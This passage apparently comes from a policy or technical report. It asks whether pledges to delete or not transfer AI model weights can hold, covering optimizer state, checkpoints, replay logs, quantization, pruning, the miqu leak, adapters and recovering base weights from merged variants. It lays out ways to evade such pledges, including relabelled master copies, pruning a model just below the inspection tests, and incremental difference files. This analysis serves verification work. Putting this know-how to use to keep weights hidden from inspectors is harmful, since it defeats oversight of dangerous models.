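The first moment, m, is a running average of recent gradients, and the second moment, v, is a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero, and m′ and v′ correct for this (m′ = m / (1 − β1^t) after t steps, and likewise for v). The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v′ makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients, usually no bigger than about η. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

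A training program that resumed with the weights but without m and v would take somewhat different steps than if it had not stopped, so it saves m and v too. *FastPersist* (2024) also lists the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) mentions the seeds of the random-number generators.

There is usually also a 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master copy, and it is the important item. Large runs use mixed precision, meaning that the chips do most of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory. Numbers this short are too coarse for the updates. In the usual 16-bit format for training, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. NVIDIA's learning rate ended at 0.0000045, so a typical update late in the run would be lost to rounding. The program therefore applies the updates to the master copy,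 then makes a fresh low-precision copy from it for the next step.

The master copy and the two moments each take 4 bytes per parameter, or 12 bytes per parameter in total. In the example, they take up 12 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the 16-bit weights.

| Stored for each weight in the example | Bytes | Total size | R if only this survives from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working copy | 2 | 2 TB | almost 0 |
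| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB | almost 0 |
| First moment (m) | 4 | 4 TB | about 1 |
| Second moment (v) | 4 | 4 TB | about 1 |

Engineers often count the master copy of the weights as part of the optimizer state. FastPersist gives Adam 12 bytes per parameter and a whole checkpoint about 14, so the 12 must include the master weights. Wan and colleagues give Adam six times the memory of the model, which is again 12 bytes per parameter against 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the contents as the master weights and both moments, which total 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

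*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a checkpoint of the Swiss 70-billion-parameter Apertus model takes about 1.2 terabytes, or 132 gigabytes after the engineers remove the "optimizer state". The removed part is about 15 bytes per parameter. Two 32-bit moments account for only 8 of those bytes, so the removed part probably also includes a complete 32-bit copy of the model.

The developer in the example could promise to delete "the model weights", wipe every 2-terabyte copy, and still keep the 12 terabytes that its staff call the optimizer state, perhaps without meaning to cheat. An engineer can then recover the finished model by reading the master copy out of those files and rounding each number to 16 bits. This takes about 10^12 operations, so R is around 10^−14.

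The two moments alone don't contain the weights. They mostly reflect recent gradients, because old ones fade quickly with the settings that NVIDIA and Ant Group both used (β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95). A gradient from 100 steps ago counts for 0.003% as much as the newest one in m, and for 0.6% as much in v. NVIDIA's run had about a million steps, so the moments summarise roughly the last ten-thousandth of it. They show the size and shape of every layer and how strongly the last batches were pushing each weight. There is no known way to work back from a few gradients to the trillion weights that produced them, so someone with only the moments would have to train the model again, perhaps with a slight head start from knowing the architecture.

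Deleting only the optimizer state achieves little, because past gradients fade quickly from m and v. A holder who keeps the weights from the 80% point but loses m and v can restart both at zero and rebuild them over a few hundred steps, perhaps with a lower learning rate at first. In a run of a million steps, that hardly changes R. A clause that lets a developer keep old checkpoints "for research, with optimizer states removed" therefore leaves the model nearly as easy to finish training as if the optimizer states had been kept.

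### Incremental checkpoints and stored updates

Full checkpoints are so large that engineers have looked for ways to save only what has changed. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts an incremental save at 5 to 20 gigabytes for the model whose full checkpoint takes 840 gigabytes. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves a layer only when its weights have moved by more than a set threshold since the last save. To recover the model, the system combines the newest saved version of each layer and its optimizer state, so the recovered model contains layers saved at different times.

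Under such a system, a file's date does not show how valuable it is. A file saved weeks before the end of a run may contain the best surviving version of a layer that barely changed afterwards. A rule that covers checkpoints "from the last 10% of training" would not cover that file, although the developer's recovery software would use it to rebuild the finished model.

At its extreme, this approach would store every update. Each checkpoint equals an earlier one minus the updates in between, so anyone with the starting weights and all the updates can compute the finished weights, apart from small rounding differences. The starting weights are easy to get, because a program generates them from a random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the right seed exactly reproduced the starting weights of published models with up to a billion parameters.

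If the example uses 25 million tokens per step, training takes 800,000 steps. Adding up the updates takes 800,000 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^17 operations, which gives an R of about 0.000000007, and requires no training data. Stored gradients would work almost as well, since the Adam formulas turn them into updates with a few more operations each. In practice, the size of the record protects against this. At 2 terabytes per step, the full set of updates would fill 1.6 exabytes, and nobody keeps that for a large model. A chain of incremental checkpoints is small enough to keep, and it works the same way. One full checkpoint from the middle of the run, plus every later difference, gives the final model without training. Most of the difference files would look harmless to an inspector who opened them one at a time.

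### Replaying a run from its log

A training log is much smaller. It lists which pieces of text went into each step and in what order, along with the random seeds and learning rates. In the example, listing the order in which the program read 2.4 billion passages would take about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The log contains no weights or updates, so recovering the weights from it requires running every step again with the original data, and R is 1.

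Abdullah X (2025) tested how exact such a replay can be in *Unlearning at Scale*. X wanted to remove particular examples from a model by repeating the training without them, but first repeated each run unchanged. The program recorded 32 bytes for every small batch of examples, plus a list of the examples' identifiers. Before each batch it reset all the random-number generators, and it used only operations that give the same result every time.

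X tested replay on two Pythia models and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, and the replays matched the originals bit for bit. For the largest, Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 stored weights and the optimizer state were identical. The log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a checkpoint. The replay took 3,192 seconds, about as long as the original run, which took 3,183.

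Each of these runs continued training an existing model for at most 1,266 steps, on a single chip with a fixed set of software. The method in X requires logging set up in advance and a saved checkpoint to start from, so it can't reconstruct an ordinary run after the fact. X makes no claim about runs spread over many chips, where the order in which chips combine their results can vary.

That order matters because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Over a long run the differences grow. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which otherwise identical runs differed by up to 2.9% in accuracy for this sort of reason. *Identically Trained Language Models* shows the same thing in language models, using replays that had the right starting weights and data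 order but ran on a different type of chip with slightly different software. The replays predicted text about as well as the original, but, as the title suggests, models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different attacks on their safety training.

Large developers can avoid much of this variation. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the makers of LongCat-Flash, a Chinese model trained on tens of thousands of chips, made every operation repeatable, so they could rerun any training step and get exactly the same error value. Wan and colleagues' engineers also relied on exact matches when they went back a few steps to check new code. Replaying a whole run at that scale looks expensive rather than impossible, though neither team reports doing it.

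A log is more useful alongside a late checkpoint. With the log, the example's 99% checkpoint and the remaining data, a developer could repeat the last 1% of training in three and a half days and, if its system is fully repeatable, recover the covered model exactly. Without the log, the developer could still produce a model about as capable in the same time, but with slightly different weights. The log therefore hardly changes R, but exact recovery would matter if a pledge defined the covered model by its precise weights or their hash, because then only the replayed version would count as the same model.

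Logs also have an honest use, which is to show which checkpoints a court order covers. If a company must destroy everything that learned from certain documents, checkpoints saved before training reached the first of those documents are clean. The log shows where that point is, and it usually comes early. X calculates that when m items are scattered at random through a run, the first appears on average after about 1/(m + 1) of the run. The company could expect to keep the first half of its run if there were one document, but less than 5% if there were 20. A company that destroyed its logs to honour a broadly worded deletion order could no longer show that any checkpoint was clean.

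## Quantized, pruned and partial versions

Developers often make smaller versions of a finished model to cut the cost of storing and running it. They can store each weight in fewer bits (quantization) or leave out some of the weights (pruning). Unlike a backup or master copy, such a version no longer contains the original numbers, but it may do nearly everything the original could.

### Rounding the weights

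The simplest kind of quantization rounds every weight to a multiple of a chosen scale, s. The program divides each weight w by s, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores only that number:

q = round(w / s)

When the model runs, the software multiplies back:

w′ = s × q

The recovered weight w′ differs from w by at most s/2, as long as q fits into the available bits.

For example, a model might contain the four weights 0.035, −0.012, 0.004 and −0.021. Four bits can represent any of 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. With s = 0.005, the program stores the weights as 7, −2, 1 and −4, and the recovered weights are 0.035, −0.010, 0.005 and −0.020. The largest error is 0.002, just under the limit of 0.0025.

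Two bits can represent only four values, so the scale has to be coarser. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also adds an offset, so the levels need not be centred on zero. With s = 0.0175, the levels could be −0.0175, 0, 0.0175 and 0.035. The weights −0.012 and −0.021 then both become −0.0175, and nothing in the file shows that they were different.

The example model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1 terabyte at 8 bits, 500 gigabytes at 4 bits and 250 gigabytes at 2 bits. Actual quantized files are somewhat larger because they also contain the scales. With one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, a "2-bit" file uses about 2.13 bits per weight. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, which also has a trillion parameters, takes up about 595 gigabytes in its released 4-bit form, according to *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh,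 2026).

### How much ability survives

Storing weights in 8 bits usually has little effect on accuracy. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared several 8-bit methods with full precision and found that accuracy stayed within 2.5% in most cases. Some official releases now come in 8-bit form. The 8-bit file for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from August 2026, takes up 173 gigabytes, according to *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026). A simple 4-bit method raised that model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 7.2%, but by only 2.1% when applied to the experts alone.

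Large models, which pledges are more likely to concern, lose less performance at 4 bits than small ones. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on six sets of reasoning problems. It averaged 74.8 at 16 bits and between 74.1 and 77.3 at 4 bits, depending on the method. Each set had at most 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. A version with 4 billion parameters fell from 72.5 to 61.2 with plain rounding, though better methods kept it above 70. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) also reports a noticeable drop for most methods at 4 bits, in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter model.

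Some large models never had a more precise public version. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi-K2.5 as natively stored in 4 bits. Its developer, Moonshot, may still have more precise numbers from training, but everyone else has only the 4-bit weights. Dadgarnia and colleagues then reduced the model's experts to 2.13 bits per weight, which we calculate brings the whole file to about 300 gigabytes. The smaller version scored higher than the 4-bit version on a programming test (69 against 61) but lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (77 against 89). They attribute the loss partly to the sample text they used to tune the rounding, which was mostly mathematics and code.

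A model's ability often collapses somewhere between 3 and 2 bits per weight, depending on the method. The table gives average scores for two models. GPTQ, a standard method, needs only a little sample text and no retraining. The methods in the other two columns are more elaborate and adjust the low-precision model until its outputs resemble the original's.

| Bits per weight (approximate) | Llama 3.1 70B, GPTQ | Llama 3.1 70B, Dadgarnia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GPTQ | Qwen3-8B, Zheng and colleagues |
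|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 57.4 | 75.6 | 2.9 | 70.7 |

The Llama scores come from multiple-choice tests on which guessing would earn about 35, so 57.4 is only about 22 points better than guessing. The Qwen tests mostly require the model to work out and write its own answer, which the 2-bit GPTQ version could hardly do. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3-4B, which solved 4.8% of a set of mathematics problems after GPTQ at 2 bits and 78.3% after a training-based method.

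Zheng and colleagues began with the original weights, adjusted them with rounding in mind, and used the original model as a teacher throughout. A thief who has only the 2-bit GPTQ file could not do the same, so these figures don't describe the repair of a ruined file. The R for that file is probably well below 1, since even badly rounded weights should be a better start than random ones, but these experiments don't measure it.

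A developer who expects to lose a model can avoid this problem by making the good 2-bit version before deleting the original. This takes little computation. Lee and colleagues compressed Kimi-K2.5 in about 28 hours on eight chips. The example's cluster of 10,000 chips would provide the same chip time in about 80 seconds. If the resulting file passes the pledge's tests, its R is practically zero.

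Quantized models can need more computation per answer than their size suggests, because, as Lian and colleagues found, they often produce longer chains of reasoning before answering. With two of the quantization methods at 3 bits, the 4-billion-parameter model produced almost four times as much text as the original. The 30-billion-parameter model produced between 19% and 60% more at 3 bits. This extra computation doesn't change R.

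### The miqu leak

In January 2024 a quantized copy of a private model appeared online, and within days strangers had converted it back into an ordinary file and trained it further. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called Miqu Dev posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on or about 28 January, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. The upload, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, came in three sizes: 25.5 gigabytes at 2 bits, 41.4 at 4 bits and 48.8 at 5 bits. At 16 bits, the model's 69 billion parameters would take 138 gigabytes.

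Users guessed from the prompt format that the model came from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the same account and adds that the company appeared to have no plans to get the files removed. On the model's page, Mensch only suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

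A user called 152334H converted the 5-bit miqu file to 16 bits. The conversion multiplies each stored number by its scale and writes the result in a format that ordinary training software can read. For the example model, this would take about 10^12 operations, so R is around 10^−14. The 16-bit file contains no more information than the 5-bit one. Given the same prompt, the two versions produced text that began with the same words but differed before the end of the first sentence, probably because the programs did the arithmetic slightly differently.

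Backyard AI's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* (2024) dates Senku, a further-trained version of the leaked model, to 6 February, nine days after the leak. According to ShinojiResearch's *Senku 70B Full*, the developer loaded the restored model at 4 bits, trained an adapter on a public set of conversations, and merged the adapter into the weights. Quantizing the model a second time evidently did not prevent further training. On a public leaderboard, the score for school mathematics rose from 67.7 to 71.3, but the average over six tests fell from 76.6 to 75.4.

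152334H did not own the leaked model but had attached a licence that forbade merging the restored weights with those of other models. Others kept building on the weights, and by April 2025 the model's Hugging Face page listed 50 merges despite the licence, along with 25 fine-tuned models, 13 adapters and 14 new quantized versions.

Although Mistral had made no promise to delete this model or keep it from others, the leak illustrates how a non-transfer pledge might fail. A customer had received the leaked copy legitimately. The copy was about a third of the size of the 16-bit weights and contained different numbers. If the customer had promised only not to pass on "the original weights", its employee could have argued that the uploaded file was not covered.

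### Removing weights, layers and experts

Pruning can remove individual weights, whole layers or, in a mixture of experts, some of the experts. Lee and colleagues combined pruning with quantization on Kimi-K2.5. They set four of the expert weights in every group of eight to zero and stored the other four in 4 bits each. The compressed model kept 96% of the original's average score on six general tests and 91% on three harder tests of reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems fell from 96% to 85%.

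An older method that removed the same share of the weights and used the same number format kept only 17% of the reasoning score. The damaged model often failed to stop generating text. When asked for the remainder of 54 divided by 6, it reached the answer early but went on to produce 260,474 characters.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed whole experts without retraining the model. They ran sample text through the model, scored each expert by its average contribution when the model used it, and removed the lowest-scoring half in every layer. The table shows how this affected a 4-bit version of Kimi K2 made by the software company Red Hat, and how that version performed when the researchers instead removed the experts that the model used least often.

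| Average score, % | All experts | Best half kept | Most-used half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

Both halves are the same size, but only one still writes code well. The sample text also affects which abilities remain. When Lasby and colleagues chose experts for several smaller models using ordinary web text instead of code, programming ability collapsed. A holder can therefore select for one particular ability, whether profitable or dangerous, and give up others.

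### How far training repairs the damage

Further training can recover some of what pruning removes. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it, and trained the remainder on 50 billion more. When they removed whole layers, the retrained half reached a loss of 2.54 (lower is better). That was better than the 2.64 reached by a model of the same size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, but worse than the 2.49 reached by one trained from scratch on 250 billion. Making every layer narrower instead gave a loss of 2.47 after the same retraining.

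The remaining model was half the size and trained on a quarter as many tokens, so the retraining took about an eighth of the original computation. In the example, that would be 44 days on 10,000 chips. But the researchers compared the result with other half-sized models, so an eighth is the computation needed for a good smaller model. R may be higher if the pledge's tests require everything that the full-sized model could do.

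Repair can also fall well short. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public version of Llama 3.1 that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens with the complete model as its teacher. The repaired model kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics and 34% on a programming test. Differences in later training may explain part of the gap. The repair was also small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so training a half-sized model on 94 billion took well under 1% of the original computation, even counting the teacher's work. The result suggests that R is above 0.01 for a model cut this way, but a repair run at R = 0.1 might do much better.

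### Copies with pieces missing

Like a pruned model, an incomplete copy lacks some of the original weights, but nobody chose which ones. A clean-up might destroy seven of eight serving shards, or a thief's download might stop at 90%. Whether the remaining weights are usable depends on which ones are missing.

Kimi K2 has 60 layers with 384 experts each. Based on the layer sizes that Lee and colleagues list, those experts account for about 99% of its 1.03 trillion parameters. The other 1% includes the router, which picks the experts for each token, and the attention layers, which let the model relate one word to another. Every token passes through these parts, so a copy with only the experts would contain 99% of the weights but produce no sensible text. To use it, its holder would have to train roughly 12 billion replacement parameters to work with the existing experts. That may cost far less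 than training the whole model again, but how much less is unknown.

If some experts are missing instead, the holder can tell the router to ignore them and use the rest. Lasby and colleagues found that removing the least-used quarter of Kimi K2's experts cut its score on short programming tasks from 63.1 to 28.4, while removing a better-chosen quarter did no harm. Experts missing by accident would not have been chosen by either method, so the loss could be slight or severe. In a dense model, every token passes through every layer, so the effect of a missing stretch of layers is closer to the damage to the Llama model before any repair.

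As with serving shards, the missing pieces may exist elsewhere. If two partners each kept a different half of the experts in every layer, plus a copy of the shared 1%, each partner's model might do poorly in tests, but together they could reassemble the complete model.

### Why a numerical cut-off fails

A clause that protects "the model weights" may not clearly cover any of these files. In the four-weight example, 4-bit rounding changes three of the four numbers, and the file's fingerprint would not match the original's. A court might well read the phrase to include the rounded copy. But a holder who wants to keep the copy can argue that the clause doesn't cover it, and that alone is a serious weakness in a treaty between rival states.

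The drafter could instead set a minimum precision and cover every version with, say, at least 3 bits per weight. Ability doesn't drop suddenly at any such threshold. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports tests of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, with different experts stored at different bit widths. The average score was 72.7 at 16 bits, 70.9 at 3 bits, 70.0 at 2.75, 68.4 at 2.5 and 62.6 at 2. A holder who must stay below 3 bits can choose 2.75 and score less than a point lower than at 3. *Any-Rate* (2026) also offers half-bit steps, and a small Qwen model scored 47.5 at 2.5 bits, compared with 39.3 at 2 bits.

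Even the number of bits per weight is open to dispute. Lee and colleagues store each surviving weight in 4 bits, but half of the weights have been removed, so the average is 2.75 bits per original weight, including the scales and a record of which weights survived. The same file could be above or below a 3-bit limit, depending on how inspectors must count under the clause.

Setting a minimum share of the weights works no better. If a clause covered only copies with at least half of the experts, a holder could keep 49% of them. Half is enough for some purposes. Lee and colleagues tested a version of Kimi-K2.5 with half its experts, and it kept 98% of the original's score on general tests. The clause would also cover the 99% copy that lacks a router, even though that copy is useless.

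A pledge could use tests of ability instead of counts of bits or weights to decide which files it covers, but the result would depend on the test. The half-sized Kimi K2 kept 99% of the original's score on short programming tasks but 46% on using tools over several turns. A holder could also prune a model until it just fails the chosen tests, then retrain it after the inspectors leave. The drafter could instead cover every file computed from the covered model's weights, whatever its precision or completeness. This would leave no threshold to stay below, but it would also cover some files too damaged to be useful.

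## Fine-tuned variants, adapters and weight differences

A clause that covers every file computed from the covered model's weights also covers every model that anyone has trained further from those weights. There can be many such models, as the miqu leak showed. How much such a file reveals depends on whether the pledge covers the original or the variant, and on what else the holder has.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

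In full fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on new data and lets the program change every weight. The result is another complete model, so a variant of the example takes up a further 2 terabytes. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the delta:

ΔW = W′ − W

Here W is one matrix of the base model's weights and W′ is the same matrix after training.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids storing a second full model. The training program leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

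W′ = W + BA

A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, which most software also multiplies by a fixed scaling factor. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter stores 262,144, or 0.39% as many as W. The product BA is a full 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and can change every weight in W, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A, which limits the changes it can represent.

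If the example model consisted entirely of such matrices, a rank-16 adapter for all of them would take up 7.8 gigabytes. Engineers can keep the adapter in its own file and apply it while the model runs, or merge it by doing the addition once and saving the result as an ordinary model. Merging takes about 3 × 10^13 operations for the example model, so R is about 3 × 10^−13 for someone who has the base model and the adapter.

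### How much ability fits in a small file

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning if they were applied to all layers. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

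Thinking Machines explains the last result by estimating how much information the training provides. Each attempt at a problem earns a single reward, which provides roughly one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million numbers. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. The one-bit estimate applies only to methods that learn from one reward per attempt, so training with more detailed feedback might need larger adapters.

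In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far smaller updates. They trained a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked answers, also limited to 13 numbers, raised it only to 83%. In a second experiment, the average score over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 after full fine-tuning.

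An inspector looking for large files would not find a 26-byte update. The update works only with software that uses the base model's weights and fixed random matrices to expand it into changes throughout the model. The base model must also have most of the ability already. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen models were pre-trained on similar problems.

Sometimes a base model can match a further-trained version without new weights. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, which solved 42% of a set of mathematics problems, with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 75%. In 99% of the trained model's answers, the first blank line was followed by the word "Okay". When the researchers forced this cue on the base model, it solved 78%. For anyone who knows the cue, R is practically zero on that test.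 The result covers one small model and one kind of problem, and long training in agentic work may add much more than a cue can bring out.

Shrinking the weight difference between a fully fine-tuned model and its base is a different task from training a small adapter. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, counting differences below 0.00001 as no change. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base, 86% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

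The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread through nearly every matrix, and the changes had almost full rank, so no low-rank adapter could reproduce them exactly. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) suggests why rank-1 adapters may succeed anyway. It models the weight change as a low-rank part that carries the new ability plus a remainder that behaves like random noise. It cites an earlier study in which copying about 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's parameters onto the base model recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. An adapter can therefore match a variant's scores without matching its weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure.

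Heavy supervised training makes deltas harder to compress. *BitDelta* (2024) stores one bit per weight, recording whether it went up or down, plus a scale for each matrix. This kept most of the performance of the models tested. For *D-QRELO* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average change per weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and older compression methods became less accurate. Across five heavily trained models, the one-bit method kept only about 44% of what fine-tuning had added. Li and colleagues combined one-bit storage with a low-rank correction, which kept about 94% at an eighth of the original size. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) reports shrinking the deltas of a 13-billion-parameter model 133-fold with no loss in average score. It would be risky to assume that the delta of a heavily trained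 trillion-parameter model would shrink as much.

The table converts these results to the size of the example model.

| What the holder keeps besides the base | Size for the example | Performance, from tests on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Full delta at 16 bits | 2 TB | Same as the variant, apart from rounding |
| Changed weights and their positions, if 14% changed | about 350 GB | Nearly the same as the variant |
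| Delta compressed as in Li and colleagues | 250 GB | About 94% of the gain from fine-tuning |
| One bit per weight | 125 GB | Most of the gain on some models, 44% on heavily trained ones |
| Rank-16 adapter | 7.8 GB | Same as full fine-tuning if the dataset is small enough |
| Rank-1 adapter | 0.5 GB | Same as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics |

### A covered base inside a kept variant

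Suppose a pledge covers the example as a base model, and its developer destroys every copy but keeps a chatbot made from it. If the developer made the chatbot by reinforcement learning alone, most of the chatbot's weights may be identical to those the developer pledged to destroy.

Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights slightly, but their structure remains. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, some of which affect its output far more than others. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that the strongest directions in a pre-trained model stay highly stable through fine-tuning. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that the directions' strengths also stay largely the same, although the strongest are somewhat amplified.

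The chatbot would therefore probably pass most tests that define the base model's abilities, so R would be close to zero. Its training to refuse certain requests may hide some of those abilities, but that training can be undone. VentureBeat reported that in 2025 a researcher turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something close to a base model.

Sometimes a holder can get the base's exact weights back. The easiest way is to keep the adapter next to the merged model, since

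W = W′ − BA

The developer can restore the base model, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the adapter's change from each weight of the merged chatbot. An inspector who overlooks the merged copy on another drive might let the developer keep the adapter because it does nothing without the base.

### Recovering the base from several variants

If the adapter is missing, several merged variants can be used instead to recover the base model's weights. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) did this using only models made from the same base, each with its own LoRA adapter merged in, without the separate adapters or any training data.

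Counting equations shows why this is possible. Take the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix again, with five variants that each used a rank-16 adapter:

W′₁ = W + B₁A₁, …, W′₅ = W + B₅A₅

The holder knows every number on the left, which gives 5 × 67,108,864 = 335,544,320 equations. The unknowns are the 67,108,864 weights of the base and 262,144 numbers for each of the five adapters, or 68,419,584 in total, so there are almost five equations for every unknown. With a single variant there are 67,108,864 equations and 67,371,008 unknowns, and many different bases would fit.

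Two variants are not enough to identify the base, although the count makes them look sufficient. Subtracting one from the other gives B₁A₁ − B₂A₂, which can be split into two rank-16 parts in many ways, each implying a different base. A third variant usually rules out the alternatives in principle, as long as the adapters changed the matrix in different directions. In practice, Horwitz and colleagues used five variants each for an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral 7B, they used twelve variants after supervised fine-tuning and eight after further training on human preferences. They downloaded the Stable Diffusion adapters from a public marketplace and trained the classifier and Mistral variants themselves.

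The method first averages the variants to estimate the base model's weights. It subtracts this estimate from each variant and keeps only the part of the difference that an adapter of the right rank could have produced. It then subtracts those parts from the variants and averages the results to get a better estimate. It repeats this a few hundred to a thousand times, without running the model.

The typical error in a recovered weight was between about 10^−8 and 10^−11, far smaller than the rounding step for a typical 16-bit weight. Recovering Mistral 7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. In the example, R would be about 10^−8 with eight variants, a thousand rounds and a few hundred operations per weight in each round.

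Some of the test conditions favoured recovery. The adapters for Mistral changed only its attention matrices, which contain less than a fifth of its weights, so the rest of the base was unaltered in every variant. With the number of variants fixed, raising the adapters' rank from 8 to 32 made recovery of the image classifier far less precise. Saving each merged variant at 16 bits would also introduce rounding errors that don't follow the low-rank pattern, and the recovered weights would probably be off by about as much as the rounding. A model can usually tolerate errors of that size, so rounding would spoil an exact match more than it would reduce the model's abilities.

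Full fine-tuning makes the base weights much harder to recover. Each new variant adds 67,108,864 equations but also 67,108,864 unknown changes, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations by one full matrix. Horwitz and colleagues say this is probably the hardest case and leave it unsolved. Variants made by reinforcement learning may be an exception, because most of their weights never change. If each of five variants had altered a different random 14% of the base's weights, taking the most common value in each position would recover about 98% of them. The real figure would be lower, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate runs tend to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

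Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but hoped that someone would find a way to train adapters so that recovery needed an impractically large number of variants. Such a defence would help a deletion pledge only if the developer adopted it before making the variants, many of which may already be on customers' machines.

### A covered variant of a public base

If the covered model is a variant and anyone can download its base, the delta is the only part left to protect. A recipient who has the delta needs little else, as the chatbot Vicuna shows. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how researchers from several universities fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. Training took a day on eight chips and cost about $300 for the version with 13 billion parameters. Meta had used 135,000 chip-hours to train the underlying LLaMA model.

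LLaMA's licence restricted what others could do with the weights, so LMSYS published the first versions of Vicuna as deltas, the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* says the delta "cannot be used directly". Users had to get the original LLaMA weights separately and run a short script that added the delta to them. This required no training and could be done on an ordinary computer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, LMSYS put the memory required at about 60 gigabytes, or less than 16 with an option that splits the work into smaller pieces.

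LMSYS first released Vicuna as a delta file, which contained the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who had LLaMA could use the file to reconstruct Vicuna, but a pledge not to transfer "Vicuna's weights" might not have covered it. In June 2023, LMSYS switched to releasing merged weights, still based on the first LLaMA, so anyone who downloaded Vicuna also received nearly all of LLaMA.

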